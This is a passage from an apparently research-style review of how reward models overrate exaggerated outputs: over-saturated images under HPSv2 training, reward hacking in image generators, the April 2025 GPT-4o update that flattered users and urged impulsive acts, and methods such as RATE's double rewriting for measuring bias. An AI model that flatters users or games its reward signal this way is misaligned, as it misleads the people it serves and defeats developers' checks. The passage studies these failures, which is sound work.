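The outputs changed in a visible direction, and human preference for them fell relative to the other methods. However, the researchers showed the excess detail only in example pictures and did not measure it. Some prompts also included requests for detail, such as one for a "highly detailed" and "intricate" picture of an avocado near an apple. ImageReward may have learned to look for detail because users often request it.

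Comparing several reward signals on one generator gives stronger evidence about the cause. *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (January 2026) trained separate versions of the generator Janus-Pro on four rewards: HPSv2, an object detector that checks whether the requested objects appear, a vision-language model that judges whether the picture matches the prompt, and HPSv2 combined with the object detector. All four versions used the same prompts and trained for up to about 3,000 steps.

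The version trained on HPSv2 produced pictures with vibrant backgrounds and striking colours, which were often over-saturated. Its HPSv2 score rose, but it did worse on measures of correct composition, and the scores began to collapse shortly after 1,200 steps. The versions trained on the object detector or the vision-language model increasingly produced simple scenes centred on the requested objects. Adding the object detector to HPSv2 did not remove the over-saturation.

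Since the generator and the prompts were the same, HPSv2 is the likely cause of the stronger colours. *Pref-GRPO* also reported severe over-saturation after training against HPSv2. Neither finding includes measurements of saturation at each step, so we don't know when the colours became stronger than people like.

All four versions also produced distorted pictures, with bent tennis rackets, duplicated limbs and, in one case, a bear's head on a human body. To track the distortion over time, the researchers built a detector by asking a vision-language model whether a picture contained anything unrealistic. A higher score meant a cleaner picture. On pairs of pictures labelled by people, one clean and one distorted, the detector scored the clean one higher 80% of the time.

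None of the four training methods raised the detector's score meaningfully, but the researchers don't report that the score fell either. The distortions may therefore be faults that the generator already had and that training did not correct, though the researchers interpret them as a loophole that training exploits. HPSv2 would not have corrected them, because on the same pairs it scored the clean picture higher in 108 and the distorted one higher in 94, which is not clearly better than guessing. If a reward model's scores don't depend on distortion, training against it doesn't push a generator to remove distortion or add it. ImageReward did somewhat better, with 133 pairs right, 62 wrong and 7 ties.

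### A stronger generator has less to gain

The researchers trained two versions of Janus-Pro, one with 1 billion weights and one with 7 billion. GPT-4o then rated their pictures for realism and aesthetic quality. After training on HPSv2, the smaller generator improved on both, with realism rising from 0.36 to 0.45. The larger generator's aesthetic rating rose from 0.55 to 0.65, but its realism fell from 0.55 to 0.47. Training on the object detector also lowered the larger generator's realism, to 0.52, so excessive colour may not explain the whole fall.

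*Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards*, an October 2026 report from the company behind the Arena leaderboard, found a similar difference between two much stronger generators, FLUX.2 and Ideogram-4. The company trained them on scores from either PickScore or its own reward model, which was trained on millions of Arena votes. For FLUX.2, the score kept rising while quality soon levelled off and then declined.

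To measure quality, the researchers had Gemini 3.5 Flash compare each trained generator's pictures with those of the same generator before training. They saved five versions of each generator during training and reported the best. Even so, FLUX.2 won only 51% of comparisons after training on the new reward model and 46% after training on PickScore. Ideogram-4, which started well ahead of FLUX.2 on the Arena leaderboard, won 27% and 33% respectively, although its training also rewarded legible text. A second judge, GPT-5.4, gave somewhat different figures but also rated Ideogram-4 as worse after training.

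These results resemble the earlier ones for BrushNet and FLUX.1 Fill, and the cause may again be a score that keeps rising past the preferred level. Alternatively, a strong generator may have less to gain, so the reward model's errors of every kind outweigh the benefits sooner. In the experiments by Gao and colleagues, a larger language model gained less from optimisation than a smaller one, and the gap between its two scores was about the same. Telling these explanations apart would require measuring colour and detail in the generators' outputs before and after training.

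Training the Arena reward model on more votes improved the generators that the researchers trained with a combination of it and other rewards, as Gao and colleagues would have predicted. FLUX.2's win rate rose from 54% with 10,000 pairs to 64% with the full set. Yet even millions of votes did not make the reward model safe to optimise on its own. Most Arena voters see pictures from released generators, which developers have presumably kept from drifting too far, so even a huge set of votes may contain few of the exaggerated pictures that optimisation produces.

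### What the drift looks like

According to the October report, pictures from a generator trained on preferences alone drifted towards "generic embellishment" and sometimes missed what the prompt requested. Other rewards caused different drifts. When the researchers rewarded the generator only for matching a checklist of requested content, its pictures lost detail and left out requested styles and scenery.

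After training on the checklist combined with a preference score, the generator made the requested objects too obvious in some pictures. In one prompt, children's toys were supposed to appear only as ghostly shapes in the steam from a cup of tea, but the generator also put a solid wooden horse on the table. It may have exaggerated how recognisable the toys were because easily identified objects earn a higher reward from the checklist than ones that are hard to make out.

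The researchers examined 205 failures of their best early version of FLUX.2, which they had trained on preferences, the checklist and a further rule against unrequested additions. They found two recurring faults. Some pictures contained unrequested, garbled text, such as meaningless letters on a napkin. Others were cinematic and photorealistic when the prompt specified an illustration style. For example, given a prompt for a scene in the style of the children's illustrator Elsa Beskow, the trained version produced something close to a photograph, while the original generator had kept the style.

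The second fault fits the definition of an exaggerated output if many people like photorealism but want very little of it in a storybook illustration. It also shows that exaggeration doesn't always lead away from realism. The garbled text is harder to classify. People may like legible lettering on a poster, and a reward model that can't distinguish legible lettering from garbled lettering might reward anything that looks like lettering. The garbled text would then be a misleading cue, like the white border in the earlier example, rather than an exaggeration.

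The researchers note that one picture alone may not show whether photorealism is excessive. So they had a vision-language model compare each new picture with the original generator's picture for the same prompt, showing it each pair in both orders. This measures the direction of drift, whereas a falling win rate measures only the resulting loss of quality. The researchers used these comparisons to withhold reward during training, but did not publish a curve of photorealism over time. The audit covered only failures, so it can't show how common each fault was.

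### The over-agreeable GPT-4o

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how an update to GPT-4o, completed on 25 April of that year, made the model noticeably more agreeable. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Lambert recounts a case in which a user reported feeling like both a god and a prophet, and the chatbot called this "incredibly powerful". OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions two days after the release and began restoring the earlier version the next day.

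The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own. One added a reward signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. User feedback can favour agreeable answers, so the new signal probably made the problem worse. The chatbot's memory of earlier conversations also contributed in some cases.

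OpenAI had tried the update on a small number of users before releasing it, who seemed to like it. The company's standard tests also looked good. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process and released the update because of the users' response.

The chatbot clearly became more agreeable, but it may not have become more agreeable than the answers people choose. If users in the trial preferred the new version, a signal based on their feedback predicted their choices correctly, and the chatbot was too agreeable only by the standard of a more considered judgement, including OpenAI's own view of how it should behave. This fits the explanation that quick choices already favour the exaggerated option, and the finding in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* that reward models chose agreeable answers about as often as people did.

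People may also disagree about when a model is too agreeable. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company's first statement on the matter, says that desirable qualities such as supportiveness can have unintended side effects, and that no single default personality can suit all 500 million weekly users.

OpenAI's explanation is weaker evidence than an experiment. OpenAI called it an early assessment and did not publish measurements of how agreeable the model became during training or how much each change contributed. It also did not explain how it turned the thumbs-up and thumbs-down data into a reward. Those buttons rate one answer at a time, so the new signal may not have been a reward model trained on comparisons.

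### Optimised images that look like noise

A generator produced the outputs in all these cases, and most remained recognisable pictures or readable answers. A search for high scores without a generator can produce outputs that are much less like anything people would recognise.

Bladon and Bent (2026), in *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2*, searched for images that would strongly activate the fusiform face area, a part of the brain that responds more to faces than to other objects. They used TRIBE v2, a network that predicts brain activity from video, and did not scan anyone's brain. They repeatedly adjusted a still image to raise the predicted activity of the face area above that of the rest of the cortex.

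The highest-scoring optimised image reached a predicted face-area activity of 0.339, about four times the 0.080 for a photograph of a face. A line drawing of a face reached 0.039 and random noise −0.020. The optimised images had eye-like regions, nose-like ridges and outlines of mouths. The highest-scoring image resembles a supernormal stimulus, but Bladon and Bent compared it with only one photograph and one drawing, and another photograph might have scored much higher. Nobody has shown the images to people to see whether a real face area responds as predicted.

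Bladon and Bent helped keep the face visible by restricting the search to greyscale images built from a coarse 64 × 64 grid. Allowing colour gave the search three times as many numbers to adjust, but raised predicted activity only from 0.339 to 0.343. The image gained a pink and teal tint and a layer of fine texture, though the face was still recognisable. The image with the highest predicted activity was not always the one that looked most like a face.

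The Center for AI Safety's *AI Wellbeing* (2026) describes a less restricted search, which optimised images for the stated preferences of language models that can process pictures. The researchers asked the models to choose between pairs of experiences. A statistical model similar to the Bradley–Terry model can turn such choices into scores if they are consistent enough, as *Do bots feel bad?* (2026) explains. The researchers then adjusted the pixels of 256 × 256 images to make the models prefer them as strongly as possible. The resulting images look like fine-grained noise to people.

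When the researchers optimised text for the same purpose, it stayed readable. One result, for the model Qwen 2.5 72B, lists warm sunlight, a gentle breeze, children's laughter, fresh bread, soft grass, a loved one's hand and a cup of tea. This is closer to a caricature because it combines more pleasant things than any ordinary scene contains.

Models described the noisy images as showing kittens, baby pandas, hearts and smiley faces. The noise may activate the same internal features as a picture crowded with pleasant things. But the images also made the models' other responses more positive, so the cheerful descriptions may come from this general effect rather than from what the noise represents.

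### Why some searches end in caricature

One reason for the difference is probably how many values a search can change. A 256 × 256 colour image consists of 196,608 numbers. Suppose the score is a weighted sum of these numbers, and the weights average 0.001 in size, some positive and some negative. If each number is on a scale from 0 to 1, changing every number by 0.01 in the direction that raises the score would add at most a faint grain to the image, but it would raise the score by 196,608 × 0.001 × 0.01, or about 2.

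On a grey 64 × 64 grid, 48 of those numbers have to change together. If their weights are unrelated, their effects mostly cancel out, and the same change adds only about 0.28. If all 48 weights point the same way, as they might for a broad shape such as the shadow beside a nose, the gain is still about 2. A coarse grid therefore removes most of the gain available from noise, but not the gain available from large shapes. The example shows only why being able to change each number separately favours noise, because real networks are not weighted sums.

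A generator restricts the search more than a grid does. In best-of-n sampling, no output can become more than n times as likely as before. If a generator draws a certain noisy image once in a billion attempts, best-of-147 sampling will produce it at most about once in 7 million rounds. Training can increase an output's probability by more than this because it changes the generator's weights. ReFL and DRaFT also use the reward model's gradients, which show how to change each pixel to raise the score. *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* gives this as a possible reason such methods are more prone to exploiting a reward model. It would explain why their pictures had fine-grained noise as well as too much detail, even though only the detail exaggerates something people like.

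Text stays readable under some searches but not others, so the medium can't be the whole explanation. The token search by Christian and colleagues produced garbled strings because nothing in it kept the results fluent. The readable text about sunlight and bread came from reinforcement learning. If a language model wrote the candidates, as is usual with that method, its training on ordinary language would have kept them readable.

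Bladon and Bent point out that earlier searches for images that activate parts of the brain often relied on a generator, so a face-shaped result might reflect the generator's tendency to produce faces rather than the preference under study. The same objection applies when researchers guide a face generator towards a high reward score, since it can produce little except faces. The direction in which outputs change is better evidence about the reward model. The same generator, Janus-Pro, drifted towards vivid colours when trained with rewards from HPSv2 and towards plain, object-centred scenes when trained with rewards from an object detector.

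Even then, a reward model that drives a generator towards vivid pictures might score some patterns of noise even higher. A researcher could check by optimising images for the same reward model twice, once through a generator and once by changing the pixels directly, and comparing the scores. If changing the pixels directly produced noise that scored far higher, the vivid pictures would be only the best that the generator could produce, and a generator with more freedom to change might produce noise too.

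## Is the preference in the reward model or in the way it was measured?

A reward model can seem to favour an attribute that has no effect on its scores. This apparent preference is called a measurement artefact, and it comes from the test materials or the analysis.

### Why average scores mislead

The obvious way to find out whether a reward model favours long answers is to score many answers and compare averages. With n₁ outputs that have the attribute and n₀ that lack it, this naive estimate is

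naive = (1/n₁) Σ r(outputs with the attribute) − (1/n₀) Σ r(outputs without it)

Comparing the average scores of long and short answers can mislead, because long answers may also be more accurate or come from more careful writers. Suppose length has no effect on a reward model's score, but correct spelling adds 2 points. If 90% of the long answers and 60% of the short ones have correct spelling, the long answers score 0.6 more on average. Collecting more answers would make this estimate more precise but wouldn't remove the error.

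In *VoirDire*, Shin and Sala (2026) prove a related limit for panels of language models used as judges. Suppose judges 1 and 2 always agree with each other, judges 3 and 4 always agree with each other, and the two pairs' scores are unrelated. One pair may be following quality and the other length, but it is impossible to tell from the scores which is which, however many answers the judges read. If someone lengthens the answers without changing their quality, only the pair that follows length will change its scores. The proof covers an idealised case without noise, in which quality and the unwanted attribute vary independently and by equal amounts.

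The quantity we want is the average treatment effect, a term from statistics. It is the average change in score when an output gains the attribute and everything else about it stays the same:

ATE = E[r(x, y(1)) − r(x, y(0))]

Here x is the prompt, y(1) is the version of the output with the attribute, y(0) is the version without it, and E is the average over all prompts and outputs. Only one of the two versions exists to begin with, so the researcher has to make the other.

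The average can also cover only the outputs that originally had the attribute (the effect on the treated, or ATT) or only those that lacked it (the effect on the untreated, or ATU). The two can differ. For example, removing the list from a recipe may lower its score more than adding a list to a letter of condolence would raise the letter's score.

### Rewriting twice

Language models can rewrite an answer to add or remove an attribute, such as exaggeration, but they rarely change only that attribute. In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2025) found that GPT-4o corrected spelling mistakes even when told to change only the attribute. If the original has mistakes and the rewrite has none, comparing their scores mixes the effect of the attribute with the effect of spelling.

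Their method, the Rewrite-based Attribute Treatment Estimator, or RATE, uses a double rewrite. The language model first rewrites the answer to add or remove the attribute, then rewrites the result to reverse the change. The researcher compares the scores of the two rewrites and leaves out the original's score. If Re(y, 1) is a rewrite of answer y with the attribute and Re(y, 0) a rewrite without it, the estimated effect for one answer is

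r(Re(Re(y, 0), 1)) − r(Re(y, 0)), if y had the attribute

r(Re(y, 1)) − r(Re(Re(y, 1), 0)), if y lacked it

Averaging the first expression over the answers that had the attribute estimates the ATT, and averaging the second over those that lacked it estimates the ATU. The ATE estimate is the average of the two, weighted by the number of answers in each group. Rewriting 25,000 film reviews twice cost the researchers about $60.

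One of their tests used an attribute that should not matter, namely whether a review starts with a vowel. The researchers misspelt some of the words in film reviews that did, and left the others alone. One review began "It wsa great to see smoe of my favorite stasr". GPT-4o removed the opening vowel by starting with "Great to see", then restored it with "It was great to see", and corrected the spelling along the way. The reward model FsfairX scored this review and a correctly spelt one as follows:

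| Review | Original | First rewrite | Second rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misspelt, starts with a vowel | −7.6 | −5.6 | −5.6 |
| Correctly spelt, starts with a consonant | −5.2 | −5.2 | −5.1 |

For the misspelt review, comparing the original with a single rewrite gives an effect of −7.6 − (−5.6) = −2.0, which would suggest that FsfairX gives lower scores to reviews that open with a vowel. Replacing the original with the double rewrite gives −5.6 − (−5.6) = 0. For the other review, the effect is 0 with a single rewrite and −0.1 with a double rewrite. Averaged over both reviews, the estimate is −1.0 with a single rewrite and −0.05 with a double rewrite. The naive estimate, which compares the two originals, is −2.4.

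When GPT-4o rewrote the second review to start with a vowel, it also changed the meaning by turning "My girlfriend" into "An ex-girlfriend". The second rewrite kept this change, so it doesn't affect the comparison between the two rewrites.

### When the side effects cancel

Reber and colleagues prove that RATE gives the right answer on average under two assumptions. One is that the rewriter's side effects don't depend on the direction of the rewrite. GPT-4o must be equally likely to make the same unwanted changes when adding the attribute and when removing it, though it need not make them every time. The other is that a side effect changes the score by the same amount whether or not the attribute is present. For example, a spelling mistake must lower the score as much in a cheerful review as in a gloomy one.

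Under these assumptions, we can write the score as a(w) + s(e), where w is 1 if the attribute is present and 0 if it is absent, and e is everything the rewriter may change by accident. For an answer that had the attribute, the first rewrite scores a(0) + s(e₁) and the second scores a(1) + s(e₂). Since e₁ and e₂ come from the same distribution, s(e₁) and s(e₂) are equal on average, so the expected difference is a(1) − a(0).

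Reber and colleagues say their method works if its assumptions hold, but they don't claim that real rewriters always meet them. In one of their examples, the rewriter seems not to. An answer listed what a degree in criminal justice "is able to" provide. When GPT-4o made the answer more negative, it wrote "is unable to", and the score fell from 0.107 to 0.039. The second rewrite made the answer positive again and brought the score back to 0.109. RATE would therefore record an effect of 0.070 for positive sentiment, but the negative version is also false, which probably explains much of its lower score. The second rewrite can't cancel this side effect because only the negative rewrite has it.

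The double rewrite does help in another example, where an assistant had asked a user to explain what "task rabbit" meant. When asked to make this reply more positive, GPT-4o explained the service, which raised the score by 0.031. The second rewrite was negative but still contained an explanation, so the double rewrite gives an effect of only 0.014.

A researcher can check for one-directional side effects by testing additions and removals separately. *RewardExplainer* does this for its proposed explanations of a reward model's choices, and counts an explanation as fully confirmed only if adding the feature and removing it both change the score as predicted. Someone still has to read the rewrites, because this check would not catch the problem in the criminal justice example, where making the answer true raises its score and making it false lowers it.

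### Tests with known answers

The first letter of a review should have almost no effect on its score, so a correct estimate in the vowel test should be close to zero. As the researchers misspelt more words in the reviews whose first letter was a vowel, the naive and single-rewrite estimates fell further below zero, while RATE's estimate stayed close to zero.

In another test, the researchers replaced the reward model with DistilBERT, a small language model trained to judge whether a text is positive. A review's length should hardly affect that judgement. They began with equal numbers of long positive, short positive, long negative and short negative reviews, then changed the mix in ten steps until every long review was positive and every short one negative. The naive estimate changed a lot as the mix changed. Rewriting once gave estimates near zero, but they became more negative as the link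 between length and sentiment strengthened. RATE's estimate was near zero at every step.

A further test measured how much helpfulness raised the scores of ArmoRM, another reward model. This effect was real, but its size was unknown. As the researchers made the helpful answers in the sample increasingly complex, the naive estimate rose, while RATE's stayed nearly constant.

These results show that RATE withstands misleading correlations in the data. They are weaker evidence that it measures the size of an effect correctly, because a method that always overstated the effect of helpfulness by the same amount would also give a constant estimate. The vowel test is also an easy test of the assumption about direction, since adding and removing an opening vowel are both tiny edits and GPT-4o corrects spelling in either case.

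### How much of the preference for length remains?

Reber and colleagues then applied RATE to several reward models that had done well in a public ranking. The naive estimates of the effects of length, complexity and helpfulness were much larger than RATE's. The researchers conclude that the well-known length bias may be mainly an artefact of naive comparison.

The paper prints eight randomly sampled answers with ArmoRM's scores, which show how this kind of artefact arises. The answers come from a forum where people ask for simple explanations. Between each original and its first rewrite, the longer version scored higher in all eight cases, by 0.019 on average. Between the first rewrite and the second, the longer version scored higher in only five cases, with an average lead of 0.002. Eight answers are too few to estimate an effect, but the texts suggest a reason for the gap. One original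 begins without a capital letter and repeats a word, and GPT-4o tidied it while making it longer. Comparing an original with only its first rewrite can therefore make a preference for tidiness look like a preference for length.

A small effect of length can still be more than people want, because a slightly higher score is enough for a reward model to rank the longer version first. RATE measures only how a reward model responds, so on its own it can't show that the model favours an attribute more than people do. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, which also used double rewriting, found such a gap by having people judge the same pairs.

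RATE's estimate also depends on what the rewriter adds or removes. If GPT-4o shortens an answer and then lengthens it, it has to fill the space with new material because the details it cut are gone. RATE therefore measures the effect of the kind of length that GPT-4o adds, while the naive estimate includes the value of the extra facts in naturally long answers. A developer who sees only the naive estimate might try to stop the reward model from rewarding those facts, even though rewarding them is not a fault.

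### Exaggeration can break the method

The assumption of no interaction looks least safe for strongly exaggerated outputs. Suppose that praise for the user adds 0.5 points to a roughly written answer and 1.5 points to a polished one, because the reward model responds to the combination of praise and polish. If the original answers are rough, praise adds 0.5 points to them. But GPT-4o polishes whatever it rewrites, so RATE compares two polished versions and the RATE estimate is 1.5. That estimate is correct for polished answers, which may be what the developer's generator produces, but not for the answers in the test set.

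An interaction can also hide a preference. If polish alone brings an answer close to the reward model's highest score, praise can add little. RATE would then estimate a small effect, even though praise considerably raises the scores of rough answers.

Exaggeration also makes the assumption about direction less plausible. Making a plain answer lavish requires inventing material, while making it plain again requires deleting some, and these tasks tend to produce different mistakes. A simple check is to rewrite the answer a third time. If both assumptions hold, the average change in reward from the second rewrite to the third should be the same size as the change from the first to the second, but in the opposite direction. If the change shrinks or grows, side effects are building up.

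For pictures, *Measuring axiomatic soundness of counterfactual image models* (2023) proposes three similar checks on an editor. Composition measures how much the picture changes when the editor is told to change nothing. Reversibility measures how far the picture is from the original after an edit and its reversal. Effectiveness measures whether the intended attribute changed, usually with a separate network that estimates the attribute from the picture. An editor needs to pass all three, because one that always returned the original picture would have perfect composition and reversibility, as *Counterfactual Generative Modeling with Variational Causal Inference* (2024) points out.

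Larger edits tend to do worse on such checks. *Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models* (2026) changed up to four attributes of an X-ray at once. As the number of attributes grew, the reversibility error rose from 0.055 to 0.069, and a measure of how far the edited images differ from real ones rose from 0.01 to 0.03. Changing several attributes differs from changing one attribute a lot, but both take the picture further from the original. A test for exaggeration needs edits that go beyond the preferred level, and the editor may be least reliable on those edits.

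### Edits that change more than the attribute

An editing tool may be better at some changes than at others. In the face study, an imbalance in the editor's training data could have made the attractive versions cleaner, leading reward models to score them higher for their image quality. The study controls for this with a test on unedited photographs.

Where real examples are not available, an unrelated edit of the same size can serve as a control. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) edited 919 medical exam questions. Swapping the patient's gender changed the answer of the language model DeepSeek-R1 in 14.9% of cases, and paraphrasing a single sentence changed it in 14.1%, a rate statistically indistinguishable from the first. Without the paraphrase control, the first result could be mistaken for a sensitivity to gender.

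The paraphrase must change about as many words as the edit it is compared with. In one test by Yang and colleagues, a small language model had to decide whether patients could manage their condition at home. It changed its answer in 6% of cases when the paraphrase altered 5% of the text, and in 14% when the paraphrase altered 60%. They then used paraphrases of matching size to recheck an earlier study, which had reported that language models were sensitive to the patient's gender and writing style. Only 5 of 120 statistical tests remained significant. All five concerned one model's response to "colorful" language, a kind of exaggeration that uses exclamations and words such as "really" and "very".

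A paraphrase can alter the meaning slightly, which makes this control too strict, and the recheck used only 100 patient descriptions. A result that doesn't exceed the control therefore doesn't prove that the attribute has no effect. But the method can detect strong effects. When the researchers swapped the patient's gender and asked whether the patient was male, the smaller model changed its answer 87% of the time.

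Yang and colleagues studied how often answers changed, whereas skew and RATE also account for direction. If edits pushed scores up or down at random, the skew would tend towards 50% and RATE's estimate towards zero, so random sensitivity alone would not look like a preference. But it can raise miscalibration and any measure that ignores direction. For example, *DynaCF* (2026) neutralises the formatting, wordiness or tone of a chosen answer, then measures the absolute change in the reward model's margin between the chosen and rejected answers. A reward model that responded unpredictably to every rewrite would look highly sensitive to formatting on this measure. The result also includes the rewriter's side effects, because the measure compares a rewritten answer with an untouched one.

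Looking at the direction of the shifts can also reveal effects too small to change many answers. Yang and colleagues swapped the gender in biographies of professors and nurses and asked the language model Qwen3-32B for each person's profession. The swap changed the answer only 0.7 percentage points more often than a paraphrase did. Yet making the subject female consistently shifted the model towards "nurse", by about 0.5 in log-odds.

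Surface changes can shift judgments consistently in one direction, in which case their effects don't average out. Ryu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When Noise Fabricates Bias*, added typing errors, informal spelling and missing punctuation to 3,822 answers to questions that invite stereotypes. Four language models judged whether each answer took a side. At realistic levels of noise, verdicts switched from neutral to taking a side up to 120 times as often as they switched from taking a side to neutral. Typing errors changed 10.7% of Llama-3.1-8B's verdicts and 1.2% of Gemma-4-12B's. These judges were assessing social bias, not quality, but the result shows how a rewriter that corrects spelling could shift scores consistently in one direction.

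Rewriting can raise scores whichever way it changes the attribute. In *How Can Rhetoric Reward-Hack AI Reviewers?* (2026), GPT-5.5 rewrote scientific papers to change how they presented their scope, in one direction or the opposite one. Among papers with low original scores, both rewrites raised the ratings by 50 percentage points with Qwen 3.5 as the reviewer and by 8.3 with GPT-5.5. Steps of 50 points suggest very few papers were involved. Still, a researcher who tried only one direction would have concluded that these reviewers preferred that direction.

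### Outputs unlike the training data

Testing with photographs instead of edited pictures removes one artefact but can introduce another, because a reward model trained only on generated pictures may score photographs unreliably. Mannering and colleagues therefore relied mainly on HPSv3 for that test.

A more general check is to train a small network to tell the test outputs from the reward model's training data, as Kang and colleagues did to measure unfamiliarity. If the network picks out the edited outputs much more easily than the unedited ones, a difference in their reward scores might come from traces of the editing.

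An exaggerated picture may be unlike the training data because it is exaggerated. If the reward model overrates it for that reason, as the missing-examples explanation predicts, the preference is real and will affect which outputs a developer selects. The preference is an artefact of the measurement only if the model overrates the picture because of some other unfamiliar feature, such as smudges left by the editor.

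### The prompt changes the score

Averages across prompts can also mislead because training doesn't determine how high the scores for one prompt are relative to those for another. Raters compare outputs for the same prompt, and the Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between the outputs' scores.

Suppose length has no effect on a reward model's scores, but answers to essay questions score 3 points higher than answers to trivia questions. If 80% of the long answers and 20% of the short ones are to essay questions, the long answers will score 0.8 × 3 − 0.2 × 3 = 1.8 points higher on average, which could be mistaken for a preference for length. Comparing two versions of an answer to the same prompt removes this error, because the question type affects both scores equally.

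Even then, the result may hold only for the prompt used. If a caption asks for a glamorous portrait, a glamorous picture matches it better, so a higher score doesn't indicate a fault. A study therefore needs several kinds of caption, as the face study had. Reber and colleagues point out that whether a text has an attribute such as helpfulness can also depend on the prompt, since a recipe is a helpful answer to a question about cooking but not to one about history.

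### The order of presentation

The order of two outputs can influence a language-model judge, which reads both, but not a reward model that scores each one separately. *Judging the Judges* originally tested formatting by always putting the version with headings, bold text and lists first and the plain version second, so a judge that always chose the first answer would have seemed to prefer formatting every time.

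The author later added pairs in the reverse order and averaged the results. On a scale where 0 means no preference and 1 means always choosing the formatted version, the five judges' scores ranged from 0.10 for GPT-4o to 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. When both answers were identical, no judge favoured either position by more than 0.04. Order therefore explains little of these judges' preference for formatting. But judges can easily call identical answers a tie, so order might matter more when two answers differ slightly.

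Two people also judged 30 of the formatting pairs. They chose the formatted version 57% of the time on average, compared with 73% to 97% for four of the judges and 53% for GPT-4o. The sample is small, but because people and judges compared the same pairs, it supports the stronger claim that those four judges favour formatting more than people do.

The same control works for pictures. *VLIC* (2025) uses a vision-language model to rate, from −5 to 5, which of two compressed pictures is closer to the original. It shows the model each pair in both orders and averages the ratings over several random seeds, which also reduces random variation between runs.

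### Scores on different scales

An effect of 0.3 points means little unless we know how widely a model's scores vary. In *RewardVerse*, Tang, Li and colleagues (2026) asked several models to rate 240 generated videos from 1 to 5. The standard deviation of the ratings was 0.203 for Qwen2.5-VL-7B and 1.500 for Gemini-3.1-Pro. An edit that raised a video's rating by 0.3 would therefore move it about 1.5 standard deviations for Qwen but only 0.2 for Gemini.

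Reber and colleagues divide each effect by a standard deviation to make reward models comparable. This works only if every model scores the same outputs, because a more varied test set increases the standard deviation and makes the same effect look smaller. With a Bradley–Terry reward model, we can instead convert the difference in scores to a predicted share of choices. For example, the gap of 2.0 between the misspelt review and its first rewrite predicts that 12% of people would choose the misspelt version.

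Skew avoids the choice of scale by counting only which version wins, but it fails when too many pairs tie. In one setup that Tang and colleagues tried, two thirds of the pairs tied because the model wrote the same rating for both videos. They reduced this problem by averaging the ratings from 1 to 5, weighted by the probability the model gave each one. A video that the model is slightly more likely to rate 5 then gets a slightly higher score, even if the model would have written "4" for both.

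### Attributes that move together

Some attributes are hard to change one at a time. An answer with more jargon often has longer sentences, and a more helpful answer usually contains more information. A regression on many labelled attributes, like the one Mannering and colleagues used for photographs, can separate their effects only if someone has labelled the relevant attributes and they don't always occur together. RATE doesn't require these labels because it is designed to hold everything else constant, including attributes no one has labelled.

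RATE can't separate attributes that the rewriting instruction combines. Reber and colleagues give the example of asking a language model to make an answer more helpful, or to make it more helpful by "providing additional relevant information or clarification". The two instructions produce different rewrites, so the measured effects are different, although a researcher might report both as "helpfulness". Trying several instructions would show how much the result depends on the wording.

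When a researcher suspects that two attributes are linked, the most direct control is to test every combination of them. For jargon and length, this means making four versions of each answer: short and plain, short and technical, long and plain, and long and technical. Suppose the reward model scores them 1.0, 1.2, 1.3 and 2.1. Jargon then adds 0.2 points to the short version and 0.8 to the long one, and length adds 0.3 points to the plain version and 0.9 to the technical one. If the researcher changed only one attribute, the result would depend on which version they started from. If they let both change together, they would credit the full 1.1-point increase to whichever attribute they had in mind.

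## How can one show that the score keeps rising past the level people like best?

Controls for measurement artefacts can show that a reward model responds to an attribute. To show that its score also keeps rising past the level people like best, a researcher needs outputs with several levels of the attribute, some beyond that point, and human judgements of the same outputs. The researcher chooses an attribute and a context, makes and checks outputs at each level, scores them with the reward model, asks people to compare them, and finds where the score and human preference each peak.

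### Making the levels

Suppose the attribute is colour saturation and the context is holiday photographs with a plain caption. The context matters because the same change can please people in one picture and not in another. In *The effects of color and saturation on the enjoyment of real-life images*, people rated 400 photographs in colour and in greyscale, on a scale from −100 to 100. Colour raised the average rating of pleasant scenes from 23 to 33 and slightly lowered that of unpleasant ones, from −41 to −43. A test that mixed beaches with scenes of violence would average two different curves of liking against saturation.

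The researcher then makes five versions of each photograph, ranging from too pale to too vivid. Two versions would show only which one is better, but five allow two levels on each side of a peak, so the researcher can distinguish a score that rises and then falls from one that rises throughout. The range of saturation matters even more than the number of versions. The same saturation study also tested photographs at half their natural saturation, but its most colourful version was the original, so it couldn't have found a peak above natural colour.

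All five versions should come from the same photograph, so that subject and composition can't explain a difference in score. *ATune* (Goyal, Ruiz and Meisami, 2026) describes an automatic photo retoucher that sets target values for 13 measured attributes, including brightness, sharpness and colourfulness, then searches for the slider settings in an ordinary photo editor that reach them. A penalty discourages settings that push other attributes off target. A researcher could use a search like this to make the five versions, giving each a different colourfulness value while holding the other attributes constant.

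On new photographs, the search reached 82.8% of its targets in the editor RawTherapee. Some attributes are also hard to change alone, because sharpening raises the measured noise and removing noise lowers the measured sharpness. If one level of a photograph fails, the researcher should drop all five versions before seeing any scores.

In a saturation test, the middle level (level 2) should go through the editor like the others, ideally by double editing (changing the saturation and changing it back). If level 2 is an untouched photograph and the other levels are edits, people or reward models may favour it only because nobody has edited it. Xu ran a control for the skin-lightness test that illustrates this risk, leaving the skin alone and changing the lightness of everything else by the same amount. The drop in PickScore's scores was statistically indistinguishable from the drop for altered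 skin, so it had little to do with skin.

The photographs should also resemble the outputs the reward model will score in use. Xu ran the lightness test on generated faces as well as real ones. HPSv2 seemed to give higher scores to darker skin on the generated faces and to lighter skin on the real ones, though both effects were small.

Before scoring anything, the researcher should check that people can see the difference between levels. A separate group, unaware of what has changed, can rate how colourful each version looks. If they can't tell level 3 from level 4, the test has only four distinct levels. They should also rate a quality that ought to stay constant, such as sharpness.

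Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, made both checks for text. They added a fixed pattern, called a steering vector, to the internal activity of the language model Llama-3.1-70B to vary how strongly it sought a personal relationship with its user through humour, simulated emotion and talk about itself. They used five strengths, from −1 (cold and formal) to +1 (warm and sociable). In a calibration study with 297 people, perceived relationship-seeking rose steadily with the strength, while the coherence of the answers showed no significant trend.

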